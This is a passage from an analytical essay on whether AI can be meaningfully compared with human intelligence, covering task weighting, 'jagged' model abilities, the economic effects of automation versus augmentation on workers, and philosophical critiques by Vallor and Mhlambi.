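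This variety does not make every comparison meaningless. "As tall as a human" is useless to someone building a doorway, but a carpenter can work with "high enough for 99 per cent of Dutch adults". A percentile of a named group, working under stated conditions, is just as definite. Majumdar's own remedy is similar, and writes the claim that a system A is AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Majumdar considers the claim undefined unless it specifies four things: the set of tasks (T), how often each task comes up (μ), the scoring rule (Π), and the budget of time, memory, computing power and outside tools (B). People do not appear in the formula, but a test also needs pass marks, which Majumdar leaves open. The obvious way to set them is by how well people do.

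### Human intelligence as a specialism

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, would object to a human standard even if everyone agreed on the baseline. They argue that a truly general intelligence could do, or at least learn, any kind of task. In their view, humans are specialists, good at a limited range of tasks, mostly those that mattered for survival, and at whatever else they can learn with the same abilities. Matching humans would therefore not make a machine general.

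Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess. People call him brilliant because he beats other people, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. This argument only replaces one baseline with another, since he is bad at chess only in comparison with computers. But the example does suggest that the best human performance may be far from the best possible. People are also poor judges of difficulty. They find walking easy and chess hard, but engineers found chess much easier to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

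Hassabis and Elon Musk replied on X in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate. They think the brain is general, like a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would make little difference even if true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

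That fraction matters less than it seems to, because almost all possible problems are ones nobody will ever want to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. But an employer has no reason to take that average. Even if "general" is the wrong word for what people can do, the employer can still ask whether a machine can do it. The argument is therefore stronger as a case that human-level ability isn't fully general than as a case that there is no human level.

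Chen and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence. They set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", according to a passage quoted in the comments at Daily Nous. That is a weak reason to ignore the view, since LeCun is among its defenders.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, which avoids having to test an endless list of them. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, with different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are a problem for that prediction, because Claude, which found the proof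 of the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad model can succeed by sending each question to a specialised part of itself, but this makes their prediction very hard to refute.

Learning speed is also hard to measure. The definition counts a skill as learned when the system exceeds humans at it, so a tester still needs a human baseline. The comparison also depends on the unit of speed. A program that masters a board game in an afternoon by playing ten million games against itself learns faster than a person when measured in hours, but far slower when measured in games. Previous experience matters too, since a lawyer who knows shipping contracts will learn aircraft leases sooner than a novice, without necessarily being a better learner.

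Deciding which tasks are important also depends on people. A machine could learn endless useless tasks, so Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility". They leave the term undefined, mention economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings, and say the choice makes little difference to their argument. Under either meaning, deciding what is useful is a value judgement that depends on what people will pay for or agree on. Predicting the shape of a protein, for example, is useful because people want medicines, even if no human score exists to compare the prediction with.

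Judging which tasks matter more can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system learns a new kind of contract in two days and a new accounting package in ten, while another needs ten days for the contract and two for the accounts. Both average six days, but the first ranks higher if contracts matter more. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because nobody can properly assess it, but their own definition also can't be fully assessed until someone defines utility.

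### Two profiles and no ranking

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think any ranking of minds on one scale is arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and fail completely in others. They see no principled way to list and weight them all. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different figure.

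They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. These terms describe how closely a mind resembles ours and don't imply that either kind is better. *The Shape of AI* discusses drawings by Colin Fraser that show human and machine abilities as shapes that only partly overlap.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), compares two of the company's models with people on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. It expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and on many tests about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.

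| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was above human level in mathematics and below it in visual reasoning, so a single verdict depends on how much each ability counts. If mathematics has a weight of *w* and visual reasoning has a weight of 1 − *w*, the model's combined score is 1.99*w* − 1.02(1 − *w*). This is zero, or human level, when *w* is about 34 per cent.

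| Weight on mathematics | Weight on visual reasoning | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −0.42 | Below human level |
| 34% | 66% | 0.00 | At human level |
| 50% | 50% | +0.49 | Above human level |
| 80% | 20% | +1.39 | Above human level |

The same thing happens with any two profiles if each is ahead on at least one ability, because putting enough weight on that ability will put that profile in front. A firm that needs tax calculations and a firm that needs building plans checked could rank the model and an average person in opposite orders, and both be right. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The model's mathematics score is relative to experts, but its visual score is relative to people in general. Comparing it with ordinary adults in mathematics too would presumably have increased its lead there.

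Majumdar proves a general version of this result: the same system can count as AGI under one set of weights but not another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. A single task is not a reasonable test of generality, so the proof doesn't show how much the verdict would vary across sensible weightings.

Another of Majumdar's theorems shows that a change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The result is weaker than the paper's summary of it, in which arbitrarily small changes are enough. In the proof, the weight that moves onto a task the system fails has to exceed the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows 5 per cent, more than 5 per cent of the weight has to move. A smaller change is enough only if the system was already failing at some of the other tasks.

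The weight given to each ability would hardly matter if abilities rose and fell together, since a system best at one thing would be best at nearly everything. AI models do show this pattern when researchers compare them with one another. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in leading models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75 per cent across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90 per cent in a group of 19 models, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually find among people.

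These figures are good evidence for a single scale of AI models, but they don't show where people would fall on it. Ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at both reading and climbing, but that doesn't help rank a ten-year-old against a cat. The tests may also overlap, according to the study of 156 models, and a model will naturally do equally well on two tests of the same thing.

Kelly and colleagues compared people with models directly and found the order of difficulty reversed. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions, at 76 per cent, and most accurate on visual ones, at 84 per cent. The models averaged 98 per cent on the mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83 per cent on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst at logical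 deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects, which people found easy.

The percentages for people and models are not comparable, because the models' come from the shorter list of questions. The researchers had also looked for questions that seemed easy to people but that some model got wrong, which may have exaggerated the reversal. The reversal is still hard to reconcile with a single scale for people and models.

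### Comparing without exact weights

Even without a sharp threshold, some cases are clear. Chen and his colleagues give the examples of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. Nobody would defend giving arithmetic all the weight in order to rank a calculator above a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves agree that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

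A comparison can therefore be sound without exact weights, as long as every defensible set of weights gives the same answer. If everyone thought mathematics deserved between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight in the Gemini example, they would all agree that the model was ahead. This is less useful for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because defensible weights are likely to give different answers for the systems in dispute.

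If a system beat people at everything, no one would need to agree on how to weight the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored +2.29 in mathematics and +0.47 in visual reasoning. Majumdar proves that no choice of weights can bring a combined score below the score on the weakest task, so Gemini 3 Pro's combined score on these two tests can never fall below +0.47. If a system beat the best person at every task, it also wouldn't matter which human it was compared with. "Above human level" is therefore coherent in this extreme case, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence, even if nobody can say exactly where human level begins.

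The verdict would still depend on the list of tasks, since adding one task the system does badly would overturn it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will get that far, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Researchers often call uneven ability "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. This index would be zero for a model that was equally far above or below people on every task. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration. It uses only two tasks, so the index is half the distance between the two scores.

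*Humanity's First Exam* covers more abilities. Its questions come in groups of four similar ones, and a model gets four tries at each question. Each score in the table below is roughly the percentage of groups that the model got entirely right.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8 | 81.5 | 33.4 | 30.5 | 51.0 |
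| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 73.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 9.4 |

Both newer models improved most on spatial or visual tasks, where the older ones had been weakest. Extra thinking time probably doesn't explain these gains, since it raised the vision score of another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, by only about three points.

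The gap is narrowing partly because scores are capped at 100 per cent, so a model that already scores 98 has almost no room to improve. A test of easy questions also cannot show whether a model is increasing its lead over people in advanced mathematics. The results are better evidence that weaknesses are disappearing than that abilities are becoming more even.

The ranking problem comes from a system's weaknesses, because the weights stop mattering once no ability is below the human baseline, however far above it some abilities are. A system that scored +3 in mathematics and +0.5 in visual reasoning would have an index of 1.25, making it more uneven than Gemini 3 Pro, but it would still be ahead of the average person on both.

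Weaknesses in judgement seem to be lasting longer than weaknesses in perception. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models improved quickly where a computer can check the answer but remained weaker at work that needs judgement. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

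In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, similarly found that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining gaps were no longer simple errors. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but did not find any of them itself.

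Morris and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven, though they acknowledge the opposing view that an advanced enough system could teach itself whatever it lacked. Testers may struggle to tell when the last weaknesses are gone. Mollick says he cannot always tell whether a disappointing result comes from a weakness in the AI, a difference in taste or his failure to explain what he wanted. A test of taste would also need a human baseline, but people disagree far more about what makes a course enjoyable than about how many mugs are in a picture.

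## Does aiming to outperform people harm workers?

A machine can replace a worker without matching humans in general, as long as it does that worker's job well enough and more cheaply. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that imitating people is a bad aim for AI partly for this reason, and he is concerned with workers' power as much as their pay.

### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that a machine that copies the ability a worker is paid for makes the worker's contribution worth less, because the employer can use either one. More of the gains then go to the people who own or design the machine. If the machine instead lets the worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker, who can bargain for a share of the gains. For example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

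Substitution also weakens workers' bargaining power. Anyone who controls something a business cannot do without can demand money and a say in decisions. For most of history, this was often knowledge in people's heads. Employers could not take it away, and nobody knew enough to run even a medium-sized business alone, so many people had some power. Once a firm has the knowledge in digital form, it can own, copy and sell it.

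Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth with everyone. But people no longer needed for production would depend on whoever controlled the technology, and could do little if those in control later cut their share. Wealth also brings political influence, which the wealthy can use to protect the arrangement. He calls the result the Turing Trap, a stable situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

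Brynjolfsson's example is free trade. Economists recommended opening markets to increase total wealth, then compensating the people who lost by it. According to Brynjolfsson, the winners grew powerful and went back on the promise to compensate the losers. This is a good reason to distrust similar promises about automation. But what happened next fits the trap he describes less well, because the losers still had enough political power to change policy. The backlash helped to bring in tariffs, though perhaps these didn't help the losers.

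Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, managers and policymakers all have more reason to automate than is good for society. Researchers find human abilities convenient to copy because people already show that they are possible. Managers see labour as the largest cost in almost every budget. They can swap a machine into a known task without redesigning the business, and can easily test whether it works. The employer saves the wages but does not pay for the wider effects of unemployment, which can include crime and addiction.

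Policymakers add to the problem by taxing work more heavily than equipment. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The first brings in far more tax because the government also taxes its wages. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the first company earned enough to pay a thousand people on top of the same profit, and would bring in more tax even under a neutral system. The tax rates are better evidence, since in 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term investment gains.

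Brynjolfsson also expects automation to create less wealth in the end. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of the ancient Greeks, from herding sheep to mending carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This argument is persuasive about machines that do a fixed list of existing jobs, but less so about AGI, because a machine that could do everything people can could also invent new medicines.

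Brynjolfsson objects to copying people more than to surpassing them. Machines that see X-rays or etch millions of transistors onto silicon far exceed human ability, but they did not take over tasks people already did by hand. He wants new benchmarks for AI-powered systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at work that already has economic value, which is the kind of target he warns against.

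### Three meanings of "zero-sum"

In a zero-sum situation, one side can gain only what the other loses. People use the term in at least three senses when describing the contest between humans and machines, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Head-to-head tests are zero-sum by design. When a GDPval grader prefers the model's slide deck to a professional's, the professional loses the comparison but doesn't lose any income. If professionals and models both improved by the same amount over a year, the win rate would stay the same and wouldn't show the improvement.

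Wages are zero-sum only when the amount to share is fixed. Machines usually change that amount by raising output or cutting costs, so workers and owners can both gain. But workers can also lose while the economy grows.

Political power is closer to zero-sum, because influence is relative. If every group doubles its lobbying budget, none has more say than before. Most people in a country could therefore become richer while losing influence over how it is run, which is the outcome Brynjolfsson fears most.

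### A translator's day

Suppose a translator produces 10 pages a day for an agency that charges its clients $30 a page. That brings in $300 a day, which is split between the translator's wages and the agency.

Now a machine becomes available that can do the same 10 pages for $60 a day. The agency has no reason to pay the translator more than $60, even if it never buys the machine. A translator who earned $200 a day loses at least $140 of it, and if the agency's price and output stay the same, the agency gains whatever the translator loses.

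*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that firms were replacing paid labour with AI at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the cost, so work that had cost $300 would cost $12 to $15. According to the paper, total demand for labour may not fall as a result, because demand for people to deploy and maintain AI could grow faster than AI replaces other labour.

Suppose instead that the $60 buys a tool that only a translator can operate, and that it raises output to 25 pages a day. At $30 a page, the day brings in $750, or $690 after paying for the tool. The translator's share depends on how easily the agency could find another translator.

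But the price may not stay at $30. Once every translator has the tool, they can offer two and a half times as many pages, and clients may not want that many. If the price falls to $10 a page, 25 pages bring in $250, or $190 after paying for the tool. The translator and the agency then share $110 less than before the tool existed, although clients pay a third of the old price for each page.

| Situation | Pages a day | Price per page | Left for translator and agency | Limit on the translator's pay |
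|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | $30 | $300 | $300 |
| Substitute available for $60 | 10 | $30 | $300, if the translator keeps the job | $60 |
| Tool for $60 | 25 | $30 | $690 | $690 |
| Tool for $60, after the price falls | 25 | $10 | $190 | $190 |

The translator breaks even at $14.40 a page, when 25 pages again leave $300 after the cost of the tool. Whether the price stays above that depends on how much more translation clients buy as it gets cheaper. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and Brynjolfsson points out that air travel then grew so much that the number of pilots rose. Cheaper tax returns would probably not have the same effect, because few people want to file more of them.

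### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

Machine translation caps translators' pay, but it could greatly help a shopkeeper who could never afford a translator. One study found that it raised exports by sellers on eBay by 17.5 per cent. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, use this and other cases to argue that automating a scarce skill can open up opportunities for the many people who lack it.

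They support the argument with a model in which a product requires two tasks, such as diagnosing patients and caring for them. Only specialists can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Output equals the smaller of the two amounts, so extra care adds nothing without a diagnosis to go with it.

Suppose a job has two tasks. A specialist who does both produces $100 of output a day, and anyone can earn $40 a day by working independently. Splitting the job between two people makes each of them 40 per cent less productive because they have to coordinate. Firms therefore hire only specialists and pay them between $40 and $100 a day.

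When AI takes over diagnosis, every worker can spend the whole day on care. Even with the same loss from splitting the job, each produces $120 a day. If the AI costs a fifth of that, $96 per worker remains. If firms compete to hire the 100 specialists and 200 other workers, everyone could earn up to $96. The other workers would more than double their income. A specialist who had earned $100 would lose a little, while one who had earned $60 would gain.

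The result depends on many people lacking the scarce skill. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose model Agrawal and colleagues adapted, assumed that every worker was already a specialist. With the same numbers, adopting AI would then reduce the most a worker could earn from $100 to $96, and there would be no one else to benefit. Even if the firm did not adopt AI, the threat that it might could push pay down.

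London's taxi drivers show both effects. They used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, until phones let everyone navigate as well as they could. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but far more people could now do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. These counts don't include drivers' hours or earnings, so they are better evidence of wider access than of good jobs.

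Clearer evidence comes from a call centre where an AI system suggested what workers should say to customers with software problems. New and less skilled workers became much more productive, while the best gained little or nothing. An engineer might have called this automation, because the system did what skilled people already did, but it narrowed the productivity gap between workers.

Augmentation can also widen gaps between workers. Personal computers, which came partly from Engelbart's plan to increase what people could do, raised the pay of educated workers while displacing bookkeepers and clerks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that whose skills a technology replaces or assists matters more than whether its designers meant to automate. Brynjolfsson partly agrees, since he wrote that most technologies both automate and augment work.

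This reply to Brynjolfsson weakens as machines become more general. Nurses gain from automated diagnosis because patients still need care that the machine cannot provide. If another machine could provide that care for less than a nurse's wage, the firm in the model would not need any workers. OpenAI's definition of AGI describes something close to that case. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the companies that own the AI will have enough market power to keep the gains.

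### When machines are better at everything

Even if machines were better at every task, people could still find work because of comparative advantage. This principle, usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, is that each producer should do whatever requires giving up the least of something else.

In an hour, a machine might translate 100 pages or hold 20 client interviews, while a person might translate one page or hold one interview. In the time each takes to hold one interview, the machine could translate five pages, but the person could translate only one. As long as machine time is limited, a firm gets more done if the machine translates and the person interviews.

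Comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay. If an hour of machine time costs $400, the machine's interviews cost $20 each, so the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If machine time falls to $20 an hour, the limit falls to $1, even though the machine is no better at interviewing than before. The person might not be able to live on that wage, and a desk and a supervisor might cost the firm more than the work is worth.

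Wages are therefore likely to hold up while machines are expensive or too scarce to do all the work people want done. Wages could even rise if cheap translation brought in so many clients that the firm needed more interviewers. They are likely to fall if machines become plentiful, do the remaining human tasks cheaply, and leave no new tasks in which people have an advantage.

### Young workers and AI

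Brynjolfsson has since helped look for these effects in employment data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks were to AI and measures changes in employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

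The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay changed little, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. In the earlier example, translators who already have jobs may keep them and their salaries while the agency stops hiring beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from augmentation using Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) explain that Anthropic counts a use as augmentation when "AI collaborates with a user to perform a task". This includes checking work, refining it together and learning.

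Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The effect shrank with age and almost disappeared among workers over 50. Augmentation had no clear effect on the youngest workers but was associated with about 2 points faster growth among those in their forties. This is some of the best evidence for Brynjolfsson's distinction, though it supports the harm from automation better than the benefit from augmentation. The usage data mostly cover existing tasks, so they would largely miss new kinds of work.

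Chat records are also an imperfect guide to what people do at work. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) describes research in which such records overrepresented generic activities, such as editing and programming, compared with surveys of workers.

The study's headline figure has risen with each version, from 13 per cent in August 2025 to 16 per cent that November (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and now 19 per cent. The earlier figures adjust for shocks to individual firms and the latest does not, so they are not directly comparable. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

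Other causes could explain part of the gap. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for education cuts the estimated effect on the most exposed young workers from about 18 percentage points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education may be part of how AI affects work, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge schools teach. If so, adjusting for education would also remove some of the effect of AI. Exposed jobs also boomed early in the pandemic, and some of their later decline only reversed that boom.

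One objection is that interest rates had started to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The team's reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), reports that adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

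The ADP sample may also exaggerate the pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore stronger for office work than for the whole economy.

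Some other studies have found no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, or compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had not been looking for one.

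Both studies could be right. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment does not rise. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the young workers' losses, leaving their total employment about 2 per cent lower. A move into a worse job could still harm someone's career, but Fairlie and Wu would not detect it.

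People still disagree directly about automation and augmentation. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that either was related to changes in employment or unemployment. An October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab's researchers wrote in 2025 that technology usually disrupts work over decades, so the lack of a clear effect so far is weak evidence about the long run.

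A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that employers had never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. The figure depends on assuming that growth from 2005 to 2019 would have continued, and the researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to the shortfall. Gould's *A weakening labor market* puts unemployment that month at 4.0 per cent, which is consistent with slow hiring and few layoffs.

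### Does the definition of AGI affect what companies build?

Even if AI is reducing hiring of young workers, the definition of AGI may not be the cause. Employers replaced workers with machines long before anyone proposed to build AGI. Agrawal and colleagues describe Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker who reportedly suspected a telephone operator of sending his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. Strowger invented an automatic switch, and the job of telephone operator, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, almost disappeared.

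Brynjolfsson blames researchers' habits of mind as well as financial incentives. Managers would want to cut labour costs, and the tax system would encourage them to, whatever AI companies aimed for. Only his argument about researchers depends on the goal of imitating people, and he supports it with plausible reasons but does not compare laboratories with different goals. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that changing researchers' goals would do much for workers, but they do not test whether different goals would change what researchers build.

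The definition and the profit motive are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same choices. GDPval's choice of highly paid occupations fits OpenAI's charter, but a company that had never heard of AGI might choose the same ones to reach customers. The employment studies can't separate the two motives either, because Claude counts as automation in some occupations and augmentation in others depending on how people use it, regardless of Anthropic's aims.

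Cases where the goal of outperforming people conflicts with profit would be better evidence. If a company gave up a profitable tool for assisting lawyers to pursue a less profitable system that could replace them, its goal would probably explain the choice. Researchers could also compare similar companies before and after one of them changed its definition of AGI. OpenAI left its charter's definition out of its 2026 principles, but its competitors, investors and technology were changing at the same time, so it would be hard to attribute a change in its products to the wording.

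The definition could still have an influence through benchmarks, since developers try to improve the scores that customers and rivals notice. A test of how much a lawyer achieves with a model would give developers a reason to improve how well the model helps lawyers, which a contest between lawyer and model does not measure. Neither Brynjolfsson nor Agrawal and colleagues show that such a test would change products, but it would be easier to try than tax reform.

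If profit has more influence than the definition, changing the costs of hiring people and buying machines should do more for workers than rewriting the definition. Brynjolfsson recommends both new benchmarks and new incentives. He doubts that officials could identify in advance which technologies will augment workers, so he would tax income from work at the same rate as income from capital, or perhaps a lower one. He compares this to a carbon tax, which encourages cleaner energy without requiring the government to choose the technology.

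## What does the comparison leave out about human life?

Tax reform might protect workers' pay, but it would not answer the objection that people are more than workers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), argues that treating people as performers of tasks shrinks our idea of a human being, and that calling a machine "superhuman" because it solves problems faster completes that reduction.

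### Vallor and Bengio

The essay grew out of an exchange with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at a machine-learning conference in September 2023. Bengio had been warning audiences and lawmakers that people might lose control of superhuman AI within a few years. Vallor agreed that powerful, unreliable systems were dangerous and needed governing, but she asked how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

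In Vallor's account, Bengio interrupted her to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as a brain. Later in the session he returned to her question in a more conciliatory tone. She says she is still not sure what Bengio believes.

His reply is strong against anyone who thinks machines can never have the qualities Vallor listed. If everything a brain does is computation, a computer could in principle do all of it, including whatever goes on when a person feels sympathy or has second thoughts. Someone who disagrees has to name something brains do that isn't computation, or explain why the same computation would produce sympathy in cells but not in silicon. Vallor considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete, but she grants that the brain might perform some kind of biological computation.

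The reply does not show that present systems have these qualities, or that a test made of tasks would detect them. But Vallor also read too much into it when she took Bengio to mean that people are only machines for completing tasks. Someone can believe that the brain is a machine and that it lets people love their children, and nothing she quotes from him rules that out.

### From tasks to people

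Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this leaves "task" undefined, and asks whether everything a human does is a task. The definition in OpenAI's charter is narrower, since it covers only economically valuable work. Playing with a child for an afternoon has no correct solution and no market price, so the charter's definition excludes it.

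Vallor calls the charter's definition a bait-and-switch, because AGI used to mean a machine equivalent to a human mind. Gubrud's 1997 definition had already left out consciousness, which complicates Vallor's history but doesn't weaken her objection to what the charter omits.

Vallor thinks the definition changes how people see themselves. If intelligence is whatever the market pays for, a machine that produces more than a person is more intelligent than that person, and nothing else about the person matters. When someone points out in a lecture that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, she finds that another person will probably answer, seriously, "But so are we." She connects this view with the industrial habit of treating workers as slow, interchangeable machines, which labour and human rights movements resisted by insisting on dignity, justice and respect.

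Games are a smaller example. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that the development of game-playing systems has reduced "play" to making permitted moves in order to win. By that definition, a grandfather plays badly when he lets a six-year-old capture his queen, even if he does it so the child will enjoy the game.

Vallor offers anecdotes, not measurements, for this change in attitudes, and some of her examples suggest the opposite. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed that home cooking gained prestige after the microwave made it unnecessary. People also kept running outdoors after treadmills arrived. Machines that write fluent but unfelt sympathy might similarly make people value sincere sympathy more, as Vallor hopes.

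She also objects to the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. A rocket flies and a forklift moves heavy things, but nobody calls them superhuman. She argues that if beating people at a task were enough, machines would have been superhuman since the Second World War, when Britain's Colossus computer broke a code faster than people could.

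AI researchers can reply that they use "superhuman" only to describe performance. Google DeepMind's scale rates AlphaFold as "Superhuman" at predicting the shapes of proteins, and nobody thinks this makes it a better kind of person. In this sense, Colossus was superhuman at one job. The word becomes misleading when writers don't name the job, as in "superhuman AIs", because readers then have to guess what the machines are better at.

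Vallor's objection would not apply to a warning about AI that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than any person. Such a warning would also cover everything that matters for safety, since a machine with no inner life can still be hard to stop.

### Intelligence between people

Supporters of the relational critique doubt that one can judge a person's intelligence in isolation. Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, blames the practice on a traditional Western idea that rationality is what makes someone a person. Mhlambi argues that AI developers inherited this idea, along with a history in which it helped to justify denying full status to women and colonised peoples.

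Mhlambi starts instead from ubuntu, an ethical tradition of sub-Saharan Africa. A common summary is *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* quotes the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who wrote that the community defines the person, "not some static quality like rationality, will, or memory".

On this view, people become and remain persons through how they treat others. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that people can lose this status by harming social progress, social harmony or human dignity, and can later regain it, though they remain biologically human throughout. Mhlambi, for example, objects to predictive policing because it treats people as separate sets of data points and so weakens both the individual and the community.

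Comparing humans and machines as separate performers can miss what people learn by working together. At a law firm, for example, a trainee may draft worse contracts than a machine, and a partner may spend hours correcting them. Those hours teach the trainee to judge a contract and the partner whom to trust, but a comparison of the drafts alone counts them only as a cost. If the firm stops hiring trainees because the machine drafts better, its contracts may improve this year, but in fifteen years it will have trained nobody to replace its partners.

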